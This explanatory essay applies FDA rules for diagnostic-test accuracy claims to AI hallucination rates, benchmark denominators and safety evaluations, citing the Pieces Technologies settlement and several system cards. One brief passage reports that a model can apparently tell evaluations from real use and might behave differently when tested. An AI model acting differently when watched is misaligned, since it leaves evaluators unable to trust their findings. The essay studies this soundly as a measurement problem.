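# What AI safety evaluations could borrow from the regulation of diagnostic test accuracy claims

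## Accuracy claims in medicine and in AI

Diagnostic accuracy is how closely a medical test's results agree with those of the best available method for deciding whether a patient has the condition. A company that wants to sell a new test in the United States submits its accuracy figures to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices there. FDA's nonbinding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) covers what a company should compare its test with, whom to try it on and which numbers may go on the label.

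Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make similar claims, such as that a new model invents fewer facts than the last one, or that they have tested it and judge the risk of serious harm to be low. The rules for these claims are much newer than medicine's. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still collecting comments on a draft guide to one common kind of AI testing. NIST's request for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

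### The two-by-two table

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma et al., 2015), a 30-item checklist for reporting accuracy studies, defines the index test as the test under evaluation and the target condition as whatever that test should detect. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. It can combine several methods, and FDA gives the example of using culture, histology and urease testing together for infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*. A reference standard can sometimes be wrong, and *STARD 2015* reserves the term "gold standard" for one that never errs.

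The intended-use population, the group of people a test is for, is only one part of its intended use. The Royal Statistical Society's *Diagnostic Tests Working Group Report* (2021), a response to the rush of COVID-19 tests onto the market, says the intended use should also specify the place and purpose of testing, the target condition and the type of specimen. The specification should cover how staff take, store and transport the specimen, and the training and facilities of whoever runs the test. The society wants a field or clinical study for each intended use.

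In FDA's worked example, 220 people from the intended-use population each give one specimen, which goes through both the new test and the reference standard. According to the reference standard, 51 have the condition and 169 do not.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 44 (true positives) | 1 (false positive) | 45 |
| New test negative | 7 (false negatives) | 168 (true negatives) | 175 |
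| Total | 51 | 169 | 220 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, here 44 of 51 (86.3%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative, here 168 of 169 (99.4%).

Neither figure is much use without the other. A test that came out positive for everybody would have a sensitivity of 100%. As FDA points out, a test whose sensitivity equals one minus its specificity has no diagnostic value, because it comes out positive just as often in healthy people as in ill ones. Combining the two figures into one for overall accuracy doesn't help either. The new test was right for 212 of the 220 people, or 96.4%, which sounds excellent, but it missed 7 of the 51 people who were ill. A test that always came out negative would have been right for the 169 healthy people, or 76.8% of the total.

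These percentages are estimates, and another 220 people would have produced slightly different ones. A confidence interval measures that uncertainty. FDA's example uses the score method, which includes a possible value p for the true sensitivity if the observed sensitivity lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of people with the condition. For 44 of 51, the interval runs from 74.3% to 93.2%. The same calculation for 168 of 169 gives a specificity between 96.7% and 99.9%. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value.

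The sensitivity estimate is based on only the 51 people with the condition, no matter how many healthy people the study enrols. Even a perfect score has a confidence interval. FDA's *EUA Authorized Serology Test Performance*, a public list of COVID-19 antibody tests that the agency allowed onto the market under emergency rules, includes a test that detected all 30 of its positive samples, yet the lower bound of its interval is 88.7%.

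Adding more cases narrows the confidence interval but does not reduce bias, which is a systematic error in one direction. If a study leaves out the patients who are hard to diagnose, measured accuracy goes up (an instance of the spectrum effect), and a larger study with the same gap would give a more precise estimate that is still too high.

### From sensitivity to predictive value

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated for people grouped by their true state, as determined by the reference standard. A patient with a positive result instead wants to know how likely that result is to be right. This probability is the positive predictive value, which is calculated from the rows of the table. Of the 45 positive results, 44 were correct, or 97.8%. Of the 175 negative results, 168 were correct, giving a negative predictive value of 96.0%.

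Both numbers belong to a group in which 51 of 220 people, about 23%, had the condition. That share is the prevalence, and a change in it changes the predictive values even when the test stays exactly as good. The derivation is short. In any group, the true positives make up a share equal to sensitivity × prevalence. The false positives make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). The positive predictive value is the true positives divided by all positives:

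PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The same reasoning for negative results gives:

NPV = (specificity × (1 − prevalence)) / [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

*How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide for test makers, gives an example that shows the size of the effect. In each of two places, 1,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

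| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 500 | 50 |
| True positives | 450 | 45 |
| False positives | 100 | 190 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 |
| False negatives | 50 | 5 |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 19% |
| Negative predictive value | 89% | 99% |

A positive result is right about four times in five where the condition is common, but only about one time in five where it is rare, because the 190 false positives from 950 healthy people far outnumber the 45 true ones. The same happens with real products. RapCov, another antibody test on FDA's list, correctly identified 27 of 30 positive samples and 99 of 104 negative ones. FDA puts its positive predictive value at 94.9% if half the population has antibodies and at 49.6% (interval 26.7% to 71.1%) if one person in twenty does.

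Sensitivity and specificity do not depend arithmetically on prevalence in this way, but Bossuyt and colleagues stress that both vary with the setting, how patients present and which tests they have already had.

### The terms on the AI side

Most of the AI systems discussed here run on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to write, summarise, translate and answer questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes the model from the system, which is the model plus whatever makes it usable, such as a chat interface. The configuration is the exact combination of model version, instructions, tools, settings and surrounding software.

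The same survey's glossary defines a hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that an AI model or system presents as factual, but researchers do not agree on this definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers from five leading conferences with the word in their titles, and found that only 35% define a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The definition affects the measured rate. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, getting 80 right, 12 confidently wrong, and 8 wrong after saying "I am not sure". Its hallucination rate is 12% if only confident errors count, as Kim and colleagues recommend, and 20% if all errors count. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of the 24, 23 said that researchers should distinguish confident errors from hedged ones, and 4 said that they had done so in their own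 work.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When the answers are free text, the scorer is often an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's output. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to validate such automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Developers publish their test results in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, for instance, describes evaluations that the company ran before release.

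### Two ways to apply the comparison

System cards contain two different kinds of accuracy claim. In the summary of its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over an earlier model. This claim is about whether the model's answers are right, so the model corresponds to the diagnostic test. The same summary reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. Here the model corresponds to the patient, because evaluators are examining it for something dangerous, and the finding raises doubt about the accuracy of their examination.

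The result of such an examination can look much like a diagnosis. In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour (a model acting against what people intend) as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

| | Medical test | AI system as the test | Model as the patient |
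|---|---|---|---|
| Index test | A new test for *H. pylori* | The AI system in one configuration | The safety evaluation: its tasks, grader and pass mark |
| One case | One patient | One question or one document | One model |
| Target condition | *H. pylori* infection | The fact that the answer is about; a hallucination is a wrong result | A dangerous capability or behaviour |
| Reference standard | Culture, histology and urease testing together | Source documents, an answer key or expert review | What the model would do in real use, which nobody can observe in advance |
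| Intended-use population | The patients the test is for | The questions that real users will ask | The models about which someone must make a decision |

The middle column is more complicated because a grader has to find the hallucinations before they can be counted. That grader, whether a clinician or an LLM judge, is also a test, and its target condition is the false statement itself.

The comparison between medicine and AI is inexact in several places. FDA's guidance covers tests with two possible outcomes, but a page of generated text may contain thirty statements, of which twenty-eight are true, one is false and one is too vague to check. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination in long conversations, describes the standard remedy, which is to split the text into small "atomic" claims and verify each. This works well for easy encyclopedic facts, but less well for technical statements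 whose truth depends on a fine detail or an exact definition.

Splitting also doesn't settle whether the rate should be counted per sentence or per note. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a 2025 study of AI-written medical text in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47%, or about 191 sentences. If a clinical note has 20 sentences and errors are independent, about 26% of notes (1 − 0.9853²⁰) contain at least one error. Errors probably cluster, in which case fewer notes contain errors but some contain many. Clustering also makes the simple confidence interval invalid, because the formulas in FDA's guidance assume that each patient supplies at most one sample, and sentences from the same note are multiple samples from one patient.

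A hallucination rate is the share of a system's assertions that are false, so it resembles one minus the positive predictive value of a diagnostic test. Like a predictive value, it will change with the difficulty of the questions. It also doesn't count omissions, the equivalent of false negatives, such as a summary's failure to mention a patient's penicillin allergy.

If the model is treated as the patient, evaluators have too few patients. An evaluator may run a thousand tasks on a model and report the score with a narrow interval. The statistics for this are reasonably well developed. The International Network asks for standard errors or intervals as a matter of course, and NIST has used data from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how a richer statistical method can often estimate the uncertainty more precisely. But such an interval describes only how well the tasks measure this one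 model, as if a laboratory had tested a thousand specimens from a single patient. The evaluation's sensitivity, in the sense of the two-by-two table, is the share of dangerous models that it would flag. Estimating it requires a collection of models already established as dangerous by some other means. If there were three such models and the evaluation flagged them all, the score method would give an interval of 44% to 100% for its sensitivity. Even that interval overstates the evidence, because successive models from one developer resemble each other far more than unrelated patients do.

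The other means are mostly missing as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and treats the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the worst that could happen. A positive finding shows that a model can do something dangerous, but a negative finding may only mean that the testers looked in the wrong place.

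The Sonnet 5 card also discusses the model's ability to tell evaluations from real use. A blood sample is the same whether or not the patient knows what the laboratory is looking for, but a model that recognises a test might behave differently in it. Adding more test items of the same recognisable kind would not correct for that. Anthropic reports only modest effects on behaviour so far and considers the trend worth watching closely.

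## How an accuracy claim is worded

Before a company presents any results, FDA wants it to describe the intended-use population, the people it studied, the target condition and the method it compared its test with. The definition of the target condition has to explain how the researchers distinguished people who had it from people who didn't. The company should also explain why it chose the comparison method and discuss that method's limitations.

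FDA recommends reporting each result as both a fraction and a percentage, such as 490/500 (98.0%), with a 95% confidence interval, which readers can recalculate from the fraction. It also asks how many people the company planned to test, tested, included in the final analysis and left out, which lets readers see whether anyone was lost between enrolment and analysis. Results from people outside the intended-use population should be reported separately, because healthy volunteers who would never take the test in practice can make it look more accurate than it is.

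Suppose the 220 people in FDA's worked example were adults with stomach pain, and the condition was *H. pylori* infection. The claim might then read: "In adults referred to a clinic with stomach pain, the test detected 44 of 51 infections (86.3%, interval 74.3% to 93.2%) and was negative in 168 of 169 people without infection (99.4%, interval 96.7% to 99.9%). We compared it with culture, histology and urease testing together, and left nobody out of the analysis." A doctor could use this claim to decide whether the test suits their patients.

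### Pieces Technologies

A much shorter claim, made by the Dallas company Pieces Technologies, led to a dispute in Texas. The company sells hospitals software that summarises patients' care and drafts progress notes. Healthcare Dive reported that its advertising put the rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and the rate of "severe" ones below 1 per 100,000, which is the same figure.

In September 2024 Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces under consumer protection law. His office said that at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company their patients' data in real time so that its software could summarise each patient's condition for staff. He alleged that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety.

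Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement in its press release. It also pointed out that the industry had no standard way to classify hallucination risk in clinical summaries, and said it had spent several years building its own. The settlement resolved the allegations without establishing the true hallucination rate.

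Pieces paid no penalty. The agreement runs for five years, though the company can ask to end it after one. Goodwin's *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company* (2024), a law firm's briefing, sets out the main terms. If Pieces uses an accuracy figure in its marketing, it must either disclose how the figure is defined and calculated or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. It must give customers documentation of the training data or models used, the product's intended purpose, its known limitations and any harmful uses Pieces knows of or could reasonably know of. It must also tell its directors and employees about the order and submit to compliance monitoring.

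FDA would have asked for much of this at the start. The intended use is clear enough from the agreement, which WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) quotes. Physicians and other medical staff are meant to rely on the products when treating patients. The population is less clear. The software has fewer chances to make an error when it summarizes one night's observation than when it summarizes six weeks in intensive care, so a hospital would want to know the mix of cases. The target condition also needs a definition, because a hospital can't interpret a severe hallucination rate without knowing whether "severe" covers a wrong dose, an invented diagnosis or a missing allergy.

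A Pieces spokesperson gave Healthcare Dive some details of the comparison method. The company drew clinical summaries at random, and a second AI system compared them with the medical records and flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed the flagged summaries. If the second system missed an error, no physician would see that summary and the error would go uncounted.

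### How many cases a very low rate needs

The remaining item is the number of summaries that Pieces checked. Suppose the true rate of severe errors is p, and reviewers read n summaries chosen at random. If errors are independent, the chance that the reviewers find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. When they do find none, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made this outcome less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

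n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, it requires about 300,000 summaries without a single severe error. If the reviewers find one, they need about 474,000 summaries to support the same claim, and if they find two, about 630,000.

Pieces had plenty of summaries to sample, since it had recently announced a total of more than 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At a rate of exactly 1 per 100,000, 54 of them would contain a severe error. If a physician needs five minutes to compare a summary with the record, checking 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. A smaller check of 1,000 summaries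 that found no severe errors would only show that the rate is probably below 0.3%, which is 300 times the advertised figure.

So it was reasonable for Pieces to use software to narrow down what physicians had to read. A filter that catches a known share of severe errors can replace most of the reading. But somebody has to measure that share, for instance by having physicians check a random sample of the summaries the filter passed, and the spokesperson described no such step.

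Companies have also advertised error rates of zero, which no sample is large enough to establish. In 2024 Magesh and colleagues at Stanford published *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of AI legal research tools whose makers had promoted them as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations. They tested three products, Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, on about 200 legal questions and found hallucinations in between 17% and 33% of the responses. The products have changed since then, so these rates are out of date. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", which can be literally true if every link leads to a real case, even when the case doesn't support what the tool wrote. Magesh and colleagues counted such unsupported statements as hallucinations.

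Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had hallucination rates of about 17%. But Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to more than 60% of the questions, either declining to answer or citing no support. More than 40% of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with roughly a fifth of Lexis+ AI's. A lawyer who compared only the two headline rates would have thought the products were equally reliable.

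### Declined answers and the denominator

The difference comes from the number that the errors are divided by. For example, a model might receive 1,000 questions, answer 400 correctly and 100 incorrectly, and decline the other 500.

| Denominator | Calculation | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 100/1,000 | 10% |
| Questions attempted | 100/500 | 20% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 100/600 | 17% |

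All three rates are correct, but they have different uses. A company estimating how many false answers its customers will receive needs the 10%. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer from the model needs the 20%, which is one minus the positive predictive value. The 17% is how often the model gives a false answer when it doesn't give the right one. It resembles one minus the specificity, if the questions the model should have declined to answer are treated as the cases without the condition.

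A model can lower some of these rates without becoming more reliable. Suppose it starts to decline half of the questions it used to answer, chosen at random. It now gets 200 right and 50 wrong and declines 750. Wrong answers fall from 10% to 5% of all questions, and from 17% to about 6% of the questions not answered correctly. They remain 20% of attempted questions, because the answers the model still gives are as reliable as before.

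Medical tests also sometimes give equivocal results, and FDA considers it inappropriate to discard these when calculating accuracy. Suppose a test is positive for 38 of 51 ill people, negative for 3 and equivocal for 10. Without the equivocal results, its sensitivity appears to be 38 of 41, or 92.7%. FDA suggests, as one option, calculating each accuracy measure twice, counting the equivocal results first as positive and then as negative. That gives a sensitivity of 94.1% or 74.5%, and the gap shows how much depends on the equivocal results. Some researchers report only the less favorable version. EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, a guide to this part of the STARD checklist, quotes a study that counted an indeterminate result in a patient with appendicitis as a false negative.

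Under FDA's method, the model failed on 10% or 60% of the 1,000 questions, depending on whether declining to answer counts as a failure. The rule can't be copied without some thought, because "I don't know" is often the best answer a model can give and usually does less harm than a confident mistake. But it is still a failure for a user who needed the answer. The simplest solution is to publish the numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

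At least one AI tester has done something close to what FDA suggests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The difference mattered a great deal in biology and cybersecurity, where Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly every question. Another testing company, Artificial Analysis, found that the older model was used on roughly 8% of tasks and published a single score that combined both models' results.

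### How two benchmarks count

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,000 short factual questions, such as the birth date of an Algerian artist. An LLM judge marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Haas and colleagues also published both shares, so readers can calculate all three hallucination rates for the models tested.

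| Model (2025) | Questions attempted | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those attempted | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 43.6% | 44.1% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 43.7% | 46.2% | 89.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 16.3% | 45.9% | 20.2% |

These models were about equally likely to be wrong when they gave an answer, but Claude Opus 4 answered far less often. Google could truthfully have advertised the lowest error rate of the three by dividing errors by attempted questions, and Anthropic could have done the same by using either of the other denominators. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the benchmark's own score with 55.6, and Claude Opus 4 came seventh with 28.3, because the harmonic mean heavily penalises a model for declining to answer.

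These rates are for models working from memory. Haas and colleagues found that models with access to tools such as web search answered the same questions almost perfectly, so a claim based on this benchmark has to mention that the tools were off. The rates also depend on how hedged answers are graded. Haas and colleagues' judge marks a tentative answer as incorrect if it commits to something false, whereas Kim and colleagues would leave hedged errors out of the hallucination rate.

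Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, made the opposite choice about declining. Their benchmark, run by Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law and software engineering. They instruct the model that declining is better than answering wrongly. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so declining a question does not lower the score. At launch, a model that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth out of 36.

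Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect, partly correct and declined ones. This is the last column of the table above, with partly correct answers added to the denominator. The drawback is that the denominator differs between models. If a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, gets four wrong and declines one, its hallucination rate is 80%, although it misled the user only four times. For a very knowledgeable model, the questions left in the denominator are also likely to be the hardest.

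The definition was unchanged in autumn 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at its "High" setting with a main score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Together these imply that the model answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 4.6% incorrectly, so its hallucination rate was more than twice the share of all questions it got wrong. These scores are not comparable with those from the original version, because Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

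### Rates reported in 2026

People often omit the denominator when they repeat a benchmark result. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported in November that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". A reader would take this to mean 4.2% of its answers, which is not how AA-Omniscience defines the rate. The figure also differs from the 11% on Artificial Analysis' page for Carbon at its High setting. The same page lists 4% for a different model, Gemini 4 Argon.

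OpenAI had coincidentally published the same figure, 4.2%, for GPT-6 Astra in September, from an unrelated internal benchmark. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the launch announcement to show that the rate began at 4.2%, dropped to 2% later that afternoon and then returned to 4.2%. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI explained that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. Variation of that size is as large as the 4.2% rate itself.

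Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card had hardly any details about this benchmark and didn't give the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate a confidence interval. The interval around 4.2% would run from 2.8% to 6.3% if there were 500 items, and from 3.8% to 4.6% if there were 10,000.

A relative claim is harder still to interpret. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a catalogue of public claims, records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. The hallucination rate could have fallen from 20% to 9.5%, or from 0.2% to 0.095%. A hospital might refuse to use a model with a 9.5% rate but accept one with a 0.095% rate.

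The size of a reported improvement also depends on the unit counted. In a chart of GPT-5's factual accuracy on real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI gave both the share of individual claims that were incorrect and the share of responses that contained at least one major incorrect claim. These rates were 12.7% and 22.0% for the older model o3, and 4.5% and 4.8% for the thinking version of GPT-5. The error rate of o3 was therefore about 2.8 times that of the newer model when measured by claims, and about 4.6 times when measured by responses.

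A stricter way to score accuracy is to credit a question only if the model answers it correctly every time. Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test, scores repeated easy questions this way (Rojas 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). The best model scored 92.4%, so it failed at least once on 7.6% of the questions, but the share of its answers that were wrong could be much lower. A model that answers a question correctly 99 times out of 100 gets 99% if each answer is scored separately, but no credit under the stricter rule.

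Developers do sometimes provide the context needed to interpret an error rate. Anthropic notes in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, so it gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Results for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, show why this information is useful. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that model's system card, it was wrong on 12.1% of the questions in a difficult multilingual test and unsure on 55.2%. That error rate was the lowest of the models compared, but about 27% of the answers Mythos Preview gave were wrong.

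In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that the error rates on one set of safety tests "are not representative of average production traffic". It built those tests from conversations that its existing models had handled badly. FDA asks for this kind of statement when it wants the study population described separately from the intended-use population. The warning helps prevent a misreading of the rates, but a customer who wants to know the error rate in ordinary use still needs another number.

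### Models without a single intended use

A developer could object that all this assumes a product with one purpose. People use the same general-purpose model to draft contracts, plan holidays and ask about chest pain, and nobody can write an intended use that covers everything or run a study for every task.

A developer can make a separate claim for each use it wants to advertise, just as the Royal Statistical Society wants a separate study for each intended use of a medical test. OpenAI's claim about medicine, law and finance already does this in part. There is also evidence that an overall rate is a poor guide to particular uses. When Jackson and colleagues divided their questions into six domains, models from three different companies took the top places, so the best choice for a law firm wasn't necessarily the best choice for a clinic.

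A test of this reply comes from Britain, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a programme called AI Airlock to explore how its rules apply to AI medical devices. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* summarises a February 2026 discussion between regulators, companies, clinicians and others, and is not MHRA policy. In UK law, a device's intended purpose is the manufacturer's official claims about what the device does, who will use it and in what clinical context, and how its output should influence decisions.

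One product discussed at the workshop, TORTUS, uses a language model to transcribe consultations and turn them into clinical notes and letters. A claim about that use can be precise, and the notes can be checked against recordings. But the use can change while the product's name stays the same. If TORTUS began to influence diagnosis or treatment, it would need different evidence and probably a different legal classification, and participants found it hard to say exactly where that influence begins. The way clinicians use it for ordinary note-taking can also change. A claim might depend on a clinician checking every note, but participants heard that clinicians may stop checking as they come to trust the software.

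The participants also doubted that wording could keep a product within its intended use. They considered a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" insufficient, and thought regulators should look at what a product actually does. They suggested technical limits, such as restricting a model's responses to predefined uses or disabling diagnostic output in tools that are not for clinical use. A company selling a narrow product can do this, but the participants recognised that customers may lose interest in a restricted tool and turn to a general-purpose model that answers anyway. To address this, they proposed that unregulated language models should stop giving medical advice altogether. That would protect some people from bad advice but deprive others of good advice, and the workshop had no data on which group is larger.

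A developer of a general-purpose model can make honest claims about individual uses, but it can't make the public stay within those uses. Medicine has a milder version of this problem, since people also use medical devices outside their intended purpose. With a general-purpose model, most uses may be ones for which nobody has made a claim. The developer could use its records of what people ask to decide which uses to study first, starting with common ones where errors would be dangerous. For uses it has not studied, the accurate wording is that it has not measured the error rate.

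## Which cases the system is tested on

Even a claim about a single use depends on which cases the developer picks to represent it. In 1978, the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein observed that a study may misrepresent how a medical test performs in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer the term "spectrum effect" to the older "spectrum bias", because tests really do perform differently in different groups of patients. The effect becomes a bias when a study's mix of patients doesn't match the people the test is for.

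### Why errors cluster near the cut-off

Many diseases are a matter of degree. A fasting blood glucose of 7.0 mmol/L or more counts as diabetes, but any single measurement will be slightly off. A small error can put someone at 7.1 below the cut-off, while the test would miss someone at 12 only if the error were very large.

Suppose the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L, and a study includes 200 people at four true glucose levels.

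| True glucose (mmol/L) | Diabetes | People | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | Yes | 50 | 49 |
| 7.1 | Yes | 50 | 29 |
| 6.9 | No | 50 | 29 |
| 6.0 | No | 50 | 49 |

The test detects diabetes in 78 of the 100 people who have it and correctly rules it out in 78 of the 100 who don't, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 78%. If the researchers leave out everyone at 6.9 or 7.1, both figures rise to 98%, although the test is no better than before.

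Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example, based on simulations, of how this could affect a doctor's decisions. A family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, and finds two published studies. One is a case-control study, meaning the researchers recruited ill and healthy people separately. They took 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The other study tested people in the general population and reported 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity.

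About 10% of the doctor's patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection. In 1,000 such patients, the case-control figures predict 97 true positives and 27 false positives, so a positive result would be right 78% of the time. The general-population figures predict 72 of each, so a positive result would be right only 50% of the time. If the doctor relied on the case-control study, they would prescribe unnecessary antibiotics much more often than expected. Adjusting the predictive value for prevalence doesn't solve this, because the formula still needs a sensitivity and specificity that apply to the doctor's own patients.

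Leaving out the hard cases among both ill and healthy people raises sensitivity and specificity, but moving a test to a healthier population usually lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. Sensitivity falls because the ill people in that population tend to have mild disease, close to the cut-off. Specificity rises because most of the healthy people are far from the cut-off. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, found this pattern in data on 1,781 women who had a cervical smear test. In routine screening, where 5% of the women had the target condition, sensitivity was 70% and specificity was 94%. Among women referred to a clinic after an abnormal smear, 62% had the condition, sensitivity was 93% and specificity was 60%.

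Differences between the patients explained only part of the gap in specificity. The pathologists who produced those figures knew each woman's history, which may have made them quicker to call a referred woman's smear abnormal. When pathologists read the same smears without that information, the gap shrank from 34 percentage points to 15.

A small group of patients can noticeably change a test's measured accuracy. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) discusses a blood test for acute heart failure in emergency patients who were short of breath. Of the 842 patients without acute heart failure, 72 had a chronic heart problem but were breathless for another reason, such as bronchitis. The test's specificity was 76%. Excluding those 72 patients would have raised it to about 82%, but they are the kind of patient emergency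 doctors find confusing.

### How much the choice of patients matters

To compare many studies of different tests, researchers often use a single measure called the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR). It is the odds of a positive result among ill people divided by the odds of a positive result among healthy people:

DOR = (true positives / false negatives) / (false positives / true negatives)

A useless test has a DOR of 1, and higher is better. The family doctor's test has a DOR of about 1,045 in the case-control study and about 30 in the general-population study. The relative diagnostic odds ratio is the DOR from studies with some design weakness divided by the DOR from studies without it. Here it is about 35.

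Real studies suggest a smaller effect. Lijmer and colleagues (1999) examined 184 studies of 218 diagnostic tests. Studies that recruited ill people and a separate control group had a relative DOR of 3.0 (interval 2.0 to 4.5) compared with studies of an ordinary clinical population. For a test with a true sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, tripling the DOR without changing specificity would make sensitivity appear to be 89%. Studies that didn't describe their patients also tended to overestimate accuracy, with a relative DOR of 1.4 (1.1 to 1.7).

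Rutjes and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the exercise with 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. Only one of the studies had no design deficiencies. The largest estimate, a relative DOR of 4.9, was for the five studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. But the interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so this result alone is compatible with no overestimate. The estimate by Lijmer and colleagues is better evidence that separate recruitment inflates accuracy.

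Rutjes and colleagues had more precise results for some less extreme choices. Studies that did not enrol patients consecutively had a relative DOR of 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1). Consecutive enrolment means taking every eligible patient who arrives during a set period. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) explains that this stops researchers from choosing which patients to include. Bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg may be an example. Kohn and colleagues describe two studies, with 146 patients in total, that enrolled whoever was convenient and found a sensitivity of 100%. A third study enrolled 183 consecutive patients, made the clinicians decide even when the scan was ambiguous, and found a sensitivity of 70%.

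The choice of patients can also make a test look worse. Studies that selected people because a doctor had referred them for the test had a relative DOR of 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9). Rutjes and colleagues speculate that doctors don't test patients who are obviously ill or obviously well, which leaves the difficult cases.

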